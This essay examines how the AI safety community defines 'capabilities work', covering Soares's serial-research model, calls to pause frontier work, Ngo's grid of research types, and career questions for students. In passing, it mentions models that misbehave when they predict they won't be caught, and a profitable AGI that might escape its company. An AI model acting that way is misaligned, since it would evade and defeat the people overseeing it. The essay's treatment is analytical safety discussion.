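# What counts as "capabilities work" in AI safety: advancing the state of the art, or learning, reproducing and selling what already exists

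## Why people worried about AI ask what counts as capabilities work

In discussions of AI safety, capabilities work means work that makes AI systems able to do more. It is usually contrasted with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, especially when the systems are very capable. Both terms are used mainly by a fairly small community of researchers, funders and forum writers. They think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, could kill everyone if it arrives before anybody knows how to control it. They argued about capabilities work largely on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. People outside this community just call it AI research, and generally see nothing wrong with doing it, for example by building a better translation model.

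So the label covers many people who have never applied it to themselves. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says there are plausibly 100,000 "ML capabilities researchers" (ML is machine learning), compared with 300 alignment researchers. The larger figure is a guess, supported only by the remark that 30,000 people attended one big conference. It seems to count nearly everyone in machine learning who does not work on alignment. Much of the dispute is about whether a request to avoid capabilities work applies to all of them.

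### From the order of inventions to a term of disapproval

The idea behind the distinction predates the disapproval of capabilities work. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of a ban could end humanity. But he thought people can affect how fast different technologies are developed, and perhaps in what order. He called the resulting policy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of the others. For example, vaccine development should stay ahead of biological weapons development.

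In the same few paragraphs, Bostrom described superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting, not one to slow. He argued that it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which nanotechnology is dangerous, and that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Applying the principle therefore requires a separate view about which technologies are dangerous, and the forum writers who applied it to AI twenty years later held a different view from his.

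By 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had distinguished between safety progress and capabilities progress within AI. They proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing progress. LessWrong's wiki page *Differential intellectual progress* quotes them as saying that progress on AI safety problems should "outpace" progress on AI capability problems, so that safe superhuman AIs come before arbitrary ones. Brian Tomasik quotes the same passage in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*, but he would replace "risk" with "suffering", which might lead someone to sort projects quite differently.

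"Outpace" allows any amount of capability progress as long as safety gains more, so a researcher whose project advances both can claim to meet that standard. The later norm, "don't do capabilities work", is much stricter.

Members of the community disagree about when the stricter norm took hold. In the comments on *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, a June 2022 LessWrong post, one commenter remembered the site as mostly neutral on capabilities research until that spring. Another pointed to much older hostility, and the first replied that those threads had attacked OpenAI's plan to give AI to everyone, not machine-learning researchers in general. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, recalled that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular position in her corner of the community, while people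 dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down.

In an August 2022 essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander asked his audience to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and Greenpeace go to the same parties. He compared this to AI, where two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest capabilities companies. He supposed that people there saw nothing odd in this, since people who build aeroplanes also want to stop them crashing. But if unaligned AI could end the world and the best hope is delay, he suggested, perhaps people should "glare a little" at friends who go into capabilities research. He also gave reasons against doing so. In Grace's summary, criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and safety researchers would lose the friendships that get them a hearing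 inside the labs.

### If alignment needs time

The argument for disapproving of capabilities work is that nobody yet knows how to align an AGI, finding out will take years, and work that brings AGI nearer leaves less time for that. But a researcher can reply that her project brought AGI a little nearer and alignment a lot nearer, so the world was better off overall.

Nate Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, explained why he does not accept this. Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research non-profit in Berkeley, California. His toy model supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research, 900 of which split into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. Those 900 could take 180 people five years or, more realistically in his view, 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing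 the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chunks that can also run in parallel, but each takes 25 years to complete, however many people are available to help.

On these numbers, hiring more people soon stops shortening the project. With 36 competent people, the parallel part takes 25 years, as long as the serial chunks. With 180 people it takes five, but the whole project still takes 25. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, so the project would finish with a year to spare. If a line of research brings AGI two years nearer, none of the four serial chunks gets finished in the 24 years left. The project then fails even if that same research delivered all 900 person-years of parallel work, which is nine-tenths of the total.

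Soares classes most work that stays close to observing how present systems behave as parallel, because many people can do it at once. His clearest example is a large number of researchers using good transparency tools to study how an artificial mind thinks. Serial work is the search for the right theory and concepts. His examples are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to withdraw for years and rethink the basics. He suggests that a field sometimes has to raise a whole new generation on half-right concepts before anyone can see how to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even a large number of brilliant people joining five years before the deadline will not be enough.

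The figures are invented, and Soares says his real picture is more complicated. Taken literally, the model also supports his lesson only in a narrow range of cases, because losing two years is fatal only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI were 60 years away, there would still be enough time, and if it were ten years away, the project would have failed anyway. Since nobody knows the date, it seems better to read the model as a claim that each lost year has some chance of making the difference between success and failure. The size of that chance depends on how much of alignment is serial, which the model takes as an assumption.

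Soares does not object to everything that raises capabilities. He is much more favourable to theoretical research on what agents and optimisation are, even where it might produce capability advances, because he thinks this research has to be done in sequence and the people doing it are discreet. He objects to people who shorten the time left for sequential research in order to get more done on work that can be split among many people.

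### The request to stop

Later that year, in December, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares (2022) asked DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Brain and FAIR (Meta's AI laboratory) to pause capabilities work, or failing that to stop publishing it. Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, wrote most of their post, *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, from Soares's notes. Soares would ideally like the whole world to pause capabilities work until it understands alignment better, though he grants that nobody can arrange this. He still thinks that one researcher or company can help by abstaining, whatever the rest do, because declining to shorten timelines (the estimates of how long it will be until AGI) leaves everyone else slightly more time.

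His reasons follow from the toy model. He doubts that current capabilities work leads to solving alignment. Where it does help, he thinks it helps with the parallel part, while the serial part is the bottleneck. He also thinks the search for a better path can begin without further capabilities progress, because researchers already understood far less than they would like about the systems they had.

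Bensinger and Soares accept that capabilities work sometimes helps alignment, and that a working AGI tomorrow would make some experiments much easier, but they expect that everyone would be dead before the experimenters had learned enough. They call AGI an essential part of humanity's long-term future and say that delaying it forever would be a catastrophe. They also rank OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic well ahead of the other two companies on safety. These concessions don't change their verdict, because they think such companies affect the world almost entirely by bringing AGI nearer.

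The post also shows how loosely people used the phrase. It first describes the work to pause as "work that might move us closer to AGI". In the comments, a correction to a reader's summary describes it as "mainstream SotA-advancing potentially-AGI-relevant ML work", where SotA (state of the art) means the best result achieved so far on a task. A student who rebuilds a published model to learn from it could fall under the first description but clearly does not fall under the second.

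### The reply that alignment needs capable systems

The main reply is that nobody can study the alignment of systems that do not exist. The June 2022 post *Confused why* makes this case at length. Its author had given up research on AI strategy because every conclusion depended on assumptions about what AGI would look like, and one false assumption could make a whole paper worthless. On this view, capabilities research provides the systems to study, and it is better done early, while limited computing power keeps progress slow. If everyone held back, the delayed progress might come in a sudden spurt, with no time to use it for alignment research.

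The author drew evidence from two recent examples. The first was Redwood Research, an alignment group that was running its experiments on language models, which exist because of the deep learning revolution. Had that revolution come later and gone faster, such groups would have had less time to learn from it. The second was InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave confident, impressive-sounding answers to questions it couldn't answer correctly. Anyone who wants a trustworthy question-answering system has to fix that fault, so capabilities researchers have their own reason to work on a problem close to deception. The author did not expect any great insight from InstructGPT alone, but hoped that many small insights would add up.

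Commenters disputed the link between building a system and understanding it. One compared AI research to engine design, arguing that an experiment which shows only that a new engine ran surprisingly well yields a few bits of information, and that understanding the engine requires putting thermometers and pressure gauges all over the inside. Most capabilities work, this commenter said, involves no attempt to do this. Someone replied that nobody can put sensors into an engine before it has been built. That seems fair, though it is a better reason to build the first engine than to build the next.

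Another commenter thought the answer depended entirely on whether doing more research now would make AGI arrive more gradually. If it only made AGI arrive some years sooner, the effect would be the same as if every alignment researcher had stopped work for those years and then resumed. The commenter saw nothing holding AGI back by years except the capabilities research still to be done, and so did not expect starting earlier to make its arrival more gradual.

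A third put the choice into numbers. Would you rather have ten years to work on the problem but see the kind of AI that will become AGI only in the last two, or have six years and see it throughout? I find it hard to state the disagreement better than this.

If the part of alignment work that must be done in sequence takes eight years and does not depend on the design, only the ten-year world is long enough for it. If no useful work can start until the design is visible, it is better to have six years after that point than two.

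Some positions fall in between. *Anonymous advice* (2023) collects expert answers on whether to take jobs that advance capabilities. It was published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. One contributor imagines a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world that survives for five years after AGI. Those five years are enough to solve half the problem, so the other half needs ten years of work before AGI arrives. In this example, having an AGI to study helps, but hurrying to build one is still a mistake.

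Some people propose getting as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stopping to do the safety work there. Grace lists this among the arguments she has heard for moving fast. Soares expects the stop to be short, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, researchers publish, secrets leak, and excited people talk themselves into continuing.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) disputes the premise of the reply. If that is right, the capabilities work of those years did not provide the benefit its defenders claimed. But it would also mean that alignment researchers have no way to check their theories, which is the position the former strategy researcher had left.

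The reply is more convincing as an account of the past than as guidance for what to do now. Deep learning did give alignment researchers something to experiment on, but that does not mean they need the next model before they have understood the last one. In the June 2022 discussion, one commenter already thought the argument had been stronger before powerful language models existed. Restraint also does not require giving up on experiments. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay, supports "capability restraint" but rejects the idea that the safety community should drop technical work to campaign for it.

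Bostrom's question about the order of inventions has taken a new form now that AI systems may do the research themselves. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insight. The author thought about the forecast for about a week and asks readers to take it lightly.

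### The question for students, engineers and founders

Most people who read these arguments were choosing a thesis topic or a first job, and the advice to avoid capabilities work conflicted with the usual ways of becoming useful. When 80,000 Hours asked 22 people about this and got 11 answers, it explained that some safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, and that many of the roles in which a person can learn enough to contribute to safety also advance capabilities. The answers differed. One expert's rule of thumb was not to advance capabilities at all, and to do it in private if it was unavoidable. Another thought that labeling a project "capabilities work" at a glance was a poor guide to whether it was good or bad.

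A student who trains a small language model to see how it works has to decide whether the request to stop capabilities work applies to her. So do an engineer with a job offer from a firm that builds on other companies' models and the founder of that firm.

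## Choosing a definition: result, purpose, effect or usefulness

People who have tried to define capabilities work would disagree about whether the student who trains a small language model is doing it. Most of their definitions appear in forum posts and comments, often in reply to someone else, and none has become official. Four ideas recur, and the labels for them are this report's own. Under the result test, work counts if it achieves something AI could not do before. Under the purpose test, it counts if its direct aim is to push the frontier, meaning the most capable existing general-purpose models. The effect test covers any work that can be expected to bring AGI nearer, whatever its aim. The usefulness test covers anything that makes an AI system more useful to a person or company.

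### Doing what nobody could do before

The result test comes from the discussion under Bensinger and Soares's request that AI companies pause. One reader feared that the request would mostly deter beginners, who need the practice. In December 2022 a second reader replied that beginners had nothing to stop, because working on capabilities "explicitly means working to advance the state-of-the-art of the field". Learning the subject does not do that, and the commenter added that most machine-learning work does not either.

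"Explicitly" is too strong, because Bensinger and Soares opened with the much wider phrase "work that might move us closer to AGI". But the result test is a good way to sort papers, because a stranger can check whether a paper reports a better score than anyone had before without guessing at the researcher's motives or forecasting the next decade.

But plenty of work speeds up AI without setting a record. In another forum discussion, a commenter lists faster and cheaper chips as clear capabilities progress, along with PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use to build neural networks. PyTorch helps other people set records faster, though it holds none itself.

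It is also unclear what "advance" means. Suppose a laboratory matches the best known score on a task at a hundredth of the computing cost. AI can't do anything on that task that it couldn't do before, but many more people can now afford to train such a system, and the laboratory can spend what it saved on a larger one.

The commenter who proposed the test exempted study because it had not "actually reduced timelines". The test treats a record as a sign that somebody has brought AGI nearer, so its accuracy depends on how reliably records indicate that.

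### Pushing the frontier on purpose

Soares (2023) took a narrower position in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* than he and Bensinger had. He called it highly anti-social to push the frontier of AI capabilities in the current paradigm, and asked people who do so "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop. He exempted alignment researchers who advance the frontier as a side effect of their work and regret it.

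One commenter asked him to consider a plan that would bring AGI somewhat nearer if it failed. If it worked, it would get the world a tenth of the way to aligned AGI, with a 20% chance of also gaining time by giving regulators evidence of danger that they could understand. The commenter suggested ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, as a possible real example. OpenAI had described the group's tests in the system card for GPT-4 (the document that reports a model's risks). The developers of AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps, had read the card and may have taken the idea from it. The commenter guessed that this had made a few weeks' difference at most, because others were building similar tools anyway.

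Soares replied, without doing the calculation, that he was making a basic point about people who push the frontier "by your own hands and for that direct purpose". He expects plenty of alignment research to be entangled with capabilities research and thinks some people accept trade-offs he would not, but he was not asking those people to stop.

Purpose seems about right as a basis for blame. People usually hold someone more responsible for what she set out to do than for a side effect she tried to avoid. A request also has to be one the reader can follow, and a researcher generally knows what she is trying to do this week even if she has no idea how it will affect when AGI arrives.

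The purpose test is a poor way to predict harm. Under this test, a safety team's work does not count as capabilities work even if a by-product of it speeds up every AI laboratory in the world. The test also counts the work of someone trying to overtake OpenAI with only a laptop, although that work will not bring AGI any closer.

M. Y. Zuo, another commenter, asked what the point of the request was with such an exemption. Zuo argued that anyone who came across it "would not believe themselves to be the villain" and would claim to be causing only occasional, regrettable side effects. Someone replied that many people consider pushing the frontier a benefit, so they need no excuse, and that any of them could find a blog post on the open internet. A third person thought Zuo had a good point, because the qualifications make it easy for people to rationalize carrying on, but still expected the request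 to have a substantial effect.

The first answer does address what Zuo literally wrote. An engineer who is proud of helping to train the next frontier model will know at once that it applies to her. But she has the least reason to comply, while a colleague who shares Soares's fears has the strongest motive to call the same job alignment work. Soares granted that some people would do this, but still thought it worth asking the many others who openly push the frontier.

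People can also deny having the aim. A comment in *Do EA folks think that a path to zero AGI development is …*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a worry that nobody will admit in time that AGI is close. Everyone could then claim to be doing "just regular capabilities" until it was too late. The commenter says stopping AGI research would in that case amount to slowing down AI research in general.

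The purpose test only makes sense if "direct purpose" means the immediate aim, which is what the person is trying to get the model to do. Hardly anyone at a frontier laboratory wants a more capable model purely for its own sake. They want to cure diseases, get rich, or keep a more careful company in the lead. If those ultimate aims were what counted, almost none of their work would be classed as capabilities work.

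### Bringing AGI nearer

The effect test is closest to the broad phrase in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*. Bensinger and Soares apply it even to unpublished work. Since information can leak, they think such work still brings AGI nearer "in expectation" (on average across possible outcomes), though possibly by much less. The test also covers chips, PyTorch and whatever ARC Evals contributed to AutoGPT. It is the relevant test for somebody who fears that AGI will arrive before anyone can align it, because the intentions behind the work don't change when AGI arrives.

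A definition based on whether work "might" bring AGI nearer requires people to predict the consequences of research. Almost anything could meet it, including teaching mathematics to a pupil who later works at DeepMind. The definition sets no threshold, so each person has to choose one.

People also tend to go from claiming that research "brings AGI nearer" to claiming that it "does more harm than good". The second claim requires them to predict the benefits to alignment as well. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that these benefits are very hard to reason about, because most of the ways the research could help have not happened yet. People can therefore reach any conclusion about the net effect, and researchers will want to conclude that their own work is good.

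The forum user 307th reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Soares about the leading companies. 307th judged OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic beneficial even while assuming, for the sake of argument, that they had brought superhuman AI one to five years nearer, that alignment would probably take decades, and that a total stop was humanity's best chance. 307th argued that their chief executives had made a total stop more likely by publicly taking seriously the possibility that AI could kill everyone. Without these companies, 307th reasoned, companies whose leaders dismissed the danger would have led the field. 307th conceded that the three companies would be harmful if a total stop were not feasible and the other assumptions held.

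Two people can agree that training a frontier model brings AGI nearer, and is therefore capabilities work under the effect test, even if one thinks the training should stop and the other is glad somebody careful is doing it.

Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum would assess how each piece of research affects each risk instead of giving it a single label. The commenter's example was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. It gives the systems more accurate feedback, so they are less likely to pursue the wrong objectives, but it also makes them easier to sell, which may hasten misuse and arms races. This approach describes research more accurately than a label does, but the researcher still has to weigh the effects.

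### Making AI more useful

The usefulness test came up in a discussion of whether alignment and capabilities differ at all. The person who asked the question noted that programmers want a chess system to win, so a system that wins more often is both more capable and doing more of what they intend. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 was better aligned than GPT-3 because its answers were closer to what users wanted, and that improvement came mainly from OpenAI using more computing power.

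The commenter who listed chips and PyTorch replied that if "capabilities" means anything that would make an AI more useful or desirable to a person or company, then alignment research is by definition a subset of capabilities research. The commenter preferred to define alignment by what the AI is trying to do. On that definition, a weak chess program that is trying to win is already aligned, and making it stronger does not make it more aligned.

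The same commenter thought the subset was very small. Chips and software libraries make AI more useful but don't improve its motives. A company could profit from an AGI with no more compassion than a human sociopath, for as long as it could keep the system from escaping. So even if companies want aligned systems, they can make a lot of money without solving the part of the problem that worries people most.

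*When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes two senses of "capability" that are easy to confuse. In the first, roughly, a system is more capable if it is better at producing what the people it works for want. Making it safer then makes it more capable, because those people presumably do not want a catastrophe. The second sense is the range of things an AI can do, which safety research may also extend. For example, a system that has to learn human preferences from examples may need a very good model of human psychology.

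*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that advance both, defines capabilities work similarly broadly, as "enhancing and expanding the abilities of AI systems", which includes improving performance on existing tasks. Read literally, this covers the student if she makes her model slightly better, even when thousands of better ones exist. The guide is partly meant to interest capabilities researchers in alignment, so its definition doesn't need to exempt anyone.

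A definition this wide is useless for assigning blame, since it covers any successful attempt to make software work better. It is more helpful for predicting what companies will pay for, but even then it misses abstract theory that may have no customers today and could still help somebody build a much more powerful system in ten years.

### Ngo's objection to sorting research at all

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems. A system is generally capable if it does well at many tasks, including ones unlike those in its training, and aligned if its goals match people's values. He thinks problems arise when people apply the two words to research and call a project "alignment" or "capabilities" according to which property it can improve.

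His first reason is that important research rarely has only one kind of effect, and researchers often discover the others only as they work. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth. In AI, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, lets researchers inspect its thinking but may also help them get more capable behaviour out of it. MIRI kept its theoretical research on agents secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

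Ngo's second reason is that alignment researchers do not agree on which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thinks alignment is extremely difficult and regards most existing research as useless or actively harmful. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, has defended research on it. Even if they agreed on what a technique does, they could disagree about whether to call it alignment or capabilities work.

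The third reason is that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. It improves performance in a fairly narrow domain, in ways that are unlikely to generalize very far. Ngo calls this applications research and says it makes some well-known comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading. The guess of 100,000 capabilities researchers looks like a good example.

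Ngo expects people to keep using the two terms anyway, so he offers replacement definitions based on the kind of research rather than its impact. He first distinguishes projects that aim to improve average performance from those that aim to prevent the worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may appear mainly when a model predicts that it won't be caught. He also distinguishes researchers who just want to make something work from those who want to understand it. The second group may study a model's behaviour or its cognition (what it represents and computes internally). Ngo compares most of today's researchers to the mid-twentieth-century behaviourist psychologists, who described what animals did and declined to speculate about their minds. He thinks this approach is reasonable for narrow systems but less so for general ones, because nobody can deduce a model's motives from its behaviour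 alone.

The two questions give a grid, with these as his main examples:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (training larger models on more data) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause failures) |
| Science of behaviour | Optimization science (how training methods work) | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) |
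| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's parts produce its behaviour) | Agent foundations (the theory of what agents are) |

Capabilities research is whatever lies near the top-left corner, and alignment research is whatever lies near the bottom-right. Research between the two corners fits each label to some degree. Ngo admits that the exact placement of each field is subjective.

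A project's place on the grid does not show whether it will help. In the comments, Ngo agreed that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations might not be an improvement, and said that a project's position should also depend on whether the research is feasible. Judging feasibility requires some of the forecasting he was trying to avoid.

A later review of *Defining alignment research* defends the general direction on different grounds. The reviewer accepts that much research helps both capabilities and alignment. But the reviewer argues that methods that work only if people can tolerate failures and fix them afterwards are often good enough to make AI more capable, and unlikely to be good enough to align it. The reviewer would also ask whether a project studies the human side of the problem, since people are confused about their own preferences and an AI has to be aligned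 to somebody.

### Defining research by the researcher's goal

One commenter on Ngo's post preferred a simpler rule. Under this rule, alignment research is research whose main goal is to make AIs aligned, and capabilities research is research whose main goal is to make them more capable. Some people wake up wondering how to design a training run that will produce AGI, and the commenter wanted them to wonder instead what would happen if their colleagues succeeded. The rule is similar to Soares's purpose test, applied to both kinds of work.

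Ngo answered with two cases that are awkward for the rule. Many interpretability researchers have neither goal and just want to know how neural networks work. The rule would also count training a frontier model as alignment research if the person did it to study the model for alignment, and Ngo would bet that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way.

The commenter readily accepted the first case and called such work basic science. The commenter disagreed that motives are harder to judge than research, because people usually state their motives, and a researcher can judge her own far more easily than the long-term impact of her work. Besides, the commenter was trying to advise people on what to work on, not decide who deserved praise.

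Ngo was thinking about grants, jobs and invitations to workshops. If alignment research is defined by having the right motives, a funder can't tell whether an unfamiliar paper qualifies without looking into the author's social circle. His example was Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, whose work Ngo considers among the most valuable for alignment. Ngo didn't know how much of Olah's motivation was concern about AI and how much was curiosity, and thought it would be odd if the classification depended on the answer. He added that curiosity has historically driven many of the greatest breakthroughs.

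The commenter then agreed that funders should judge whether a proposal seems useful for alignment, not what its author intends. That seems right. The goal-based rule works for people choosing their own work, but it fails when funding depends on the answer, because applicants will learn to state the right goal. People who judge the work directly can still disagree. Another participant, who had a detailed view of the alignment problem, considered Olah's work interesting but almost irrelevant to it.

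### A record in medical imaging

Suppose a hospital research group trains a neural network to find small tumours in chest scans. The network beats the previous best score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of scans with known answers, by two percentage points.

This is capabilities work under the result test because the group advanced the state of the art on that task. But the commenter who proposed the test treated records as a sign that AGI was getting nearer, and this record may not be such a sign. The test could count only records on general abilities, but then somebody would have to decide which abilities are general.

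The tumour detector does not count as capabilities work under the purpose test. The group wanted the record, but a tumour detector is far from the frontier of general-purpose models that Soares was writing about.

Under the effect test, the answer depends on how the group did it. If they collected more scans and had better radiologists label them, the effect on AGI is probably nil. If they invented a training method that also works on other networks, the effect could be considerable. They might not know which they had done. A method designed for a narrow purpose can have wider effects. In 2015, researchers in Freiburg published the U-Net, a network design for outlining cells and other structures in biomedical images. It later became a core component of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, though whether image generators bring AGI nearer is debatable.

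Whether a network passes the usefulness test depends on the hospital where it is used. A two-point gain that sets a benchmark record may disappear when the scans come from a different machine, and doctors would then not want the network. A network with a lower score that doctors could rely on would pass the usefulness test but fail the result test.

Ngo would call the project applications research, which is probably what most people would intuitively call it. But his grid alone would put it in the top-left corner, next to scaling, because it is engineering to improve average performance. He excludes such work from capabilities research because it is too narrow, and neither axis of the grid measures narrowness.

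### Why the definitions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase to answer several questions. Soares wanted to tell certain people to stop, so he needed a description they could recognize themselves in. The commenter with the result test wanted to reassure beginners. A funder has to compare proposals, and a forecaster wants to know when AGI will arrive. There is no reason to expect one definition to serve all four purposes.

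TW123, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people are often asking yet another question, roughly whether somebody is a good person for doing the research. TW123 would instead ask whether the work has a chance of reducing existential risk from AI, after allowing for any harm it does by changing timelines, and whether the market, governments and social status provide too little incentive for it. The second question makes better use of the usefulness test, because if companies will pay well for a piece of safety research anyway, a researcher worried about existential risk can probably do more good elsewhere.

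The rest of the disagreement is about what drives progress in AI. If progress comes mostly from a few new results at leading laboratories, the result test is a fair substitute for the effect test, and most people in machine learning can stop worrying. One participant in the December 2022 discussion held something like this view, and thought an hour of a very effective researcher's time at a well-funded laboratory was worth vastly more than an hour of a student's with little computing power. If progress comes from accumulating better tools, chips, engineers and investment, new results are only the most visible part of it, and the effect test has to cover many people who never produce one.

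307th put more weight on computing power, and expected human-level AGI to need a lot more of it than anybody then had. In the December 2022 discussion, the same commenter estimated that if a fifth of all capabilities researchers left to work on alignment, progress would slow by only about 5 to 10%, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and computing power accounts for half of the progress. These figures are guesses, but someone who accepts them will think it matters little how most individuals classify their work. Soares would take even a 5% slowdown seriously, because he thinks each delay gives sequential research more time.

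Alignment may not be a separate activity from other AI research. 307th compared it to nuclear fusion, where nobody can do the safety research apart from the research on making fusion work, and expected alignment work to look a lot like regular AI work. If that is correct, a researcher who avoids everything that counts as capabilities work also gives up most of her chances to help with alignment. 307th was not very confident of this view, and allowed that theoretical work done apart from everyday AI research might be necessary.

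## Judging study, practice and doctoral research

Someone who wants to help with alignment has to learn machine learning first, and some of the best practice looks a lot like capabilities work. 307th raised this in a December 2022 comment on *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*. 307th agreed that some people at OpenAI should start thinking deeply about alignment, because OpenAI was likely to advance capabilities a good deal and its staff had the expertise to make progress on alignment. But 307th feared that the request would mostly deter beginners, who would gain from doing capabilities work for a while even if they never published anything.

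### Learning by trying for a record

307th used Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example, predicting that if he took a break from alignment and spent six months trying to make an AI good at Atari games, he would be much more effective afterwards and would realize that AGI was less imminent than he believed. Atari games are a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions raise its score.

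The commenter who replied with the result test gave their own six months of studying reinforcement learning and Transformers (the network design behind current language models) as an example of harmless study.

307th, however, recommended going beyond study and trying to beat the best known score on an Atari benchmark, because thinking of something new and testing it teaches much more than reading about what worked in the past. 307th described constantly having ideas for improvements while learning about deep learning. Most of them failed, had already been tried, or turned out to be more complicated, but 307th learned a great deal each time. In 307th's view, a learner who avoided every such idea for fear of hastening AGI would not delay it, but would understand AI less well and be more frightened, since untested ideas all look as if they might work.

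The first part of this is convincing, and most people who have tried to get a neural network to work would probably recognize it. The part about fear is weaker. A beginner whose ideas keep failing learns that beginners' ideas usually fail, but learns little about how fast a well-funded laboratory is moving. In 2022, AGI still seemed a long way off to 307th, partly because reinforcement learning had made slow progress on games and partly because ChatGPT was much worse than expected. Another participant agreed that reinforcement learning needed fundamental breakthroughs but did not think they would take many years, because the big laboratories were about to focus on it.

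A third commenter agreed that people learn machine learning mainly from experience, but said learners had other options besides chasing an Atari record or reading old papers. They could also reimplement existing results and explore how robust they are, for example by changing the settings to see when the method breaks. The commenter didn't think most Atari records mattered much to cutting-edge capabilities, and wouldn't recommend spending a lot of time on them. The commenter advised any learner who did stumble on an important insight to keep it private.

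Some evidence suggests that rebuilding known results is an effective way to learn. ARENA, a London course that trains people for technical work in AI safety, relies heavily on it. Its participants build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch, replicate results from important interpretability papers, and program a DQN agent, which uses the method that DeepMind made famous on Atari games. In the summer of 2026, the 26 participants rated their confidence in building such an agent at 3.3 out of 10 before the course and 7.9 after it. They estimated that learning the five-week curriculum equally well on their own would have taken about 9.6 weeks.

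These are the participants' own ratings, and the course had no comparison group that spent the same weeks trying to invent something. So 307th could still be right that a failed attempt at a record teaches more than a successful reconstruction. But the ARENA results suggest that a learner who wants to avoid even a small risk of advancing capabilities has better options than reading.

The attempt on Atari is also fairly easy to defend under most of the definitions. Under the result test, it becomes capabilities work only if it succeeds. It does not count under the purpose test, because a program that plays old video games is far from the frontier of general-purpose models. The effect test is the only one likely to be a problem for the learner, and only if the method that works on Atari also works elsewhere.

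### The doctoral student who has to publish

Doctoral students have less freedom than people learning at home, because they usually have to publish something new. 307th saw a prospective student worry about this in a discussion on Scott Alexander's blog. Someone advised the student that, if they couldn't avoid capabilities research, they should at least work on something not particularly important.

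307th thought this was bad advice because students who spend years avoiding the important questions will become worse researchers. They would also be avoiding those questions at the stage when learning matters most and the risk of hastening AGI is lowest. 307th pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain, Nvidia, universities all over the world and the Chinese government were advancing the field, and that computers were improving as well. In 307th's view, OpenAI leaving the race would have a small but real effect on when AGI arrives, while the effect of one bright doctoral candidate leaving would be "about zero".

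The third commenter replied that a student can think deeply about AI without working on anything critical to building AGI. Publishing makes the difference here. Somebody who must publish to advance, and who accepts Soares's argument about sequential research, should not seek the results that AGI developers need most if they could build skills or work on safety instead.

But the same commenter doubted that many students face this problem, and thought most machine-learning doctorates contribute nothing meaningful to capabilities. Before GPT, many language researchers adjusted small networks to do better on single tasks, and larger general models then made much of that work obsolete. The commenter expected the same to happen to a lot of research on understanding video.

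That is reassuring about the typical thesis but doesn't help much in judging a particular one. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 as a better design for machine translation, which also looked like work on a single task at the time. A student can at least ask whether a method would still be useful with a hundred times more data and computing power. If it would, the thesis deserves more thought before publication. If it only raises the score on one dataset by a point, the student probably doesn't need to worry that it will advance AGI.

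The two sides disagree less than they seem to. 307th mostly objects to students who hold back from thinking hard, while the third commenter objects to students who seek out critical problems and publish the answers. A student who works on a difficult question in interpretability or robustness could satisfy both.

### 307th's case against withdrawal

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an October 2023 essay by 307th, extended the argument. It distinguishes three ways to slow AI down: governments can regulate everyone, companies can agree to stop together, or individuals who worry about AI can stay out of the field. 307th criticized only the last, calling it "individual withdrawal". The term covers a student who decides against a doctorate in AI, a programmer who drops an idea for an app, and an alignment researcher who abandons a promising question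 because the answer might help capabilities.

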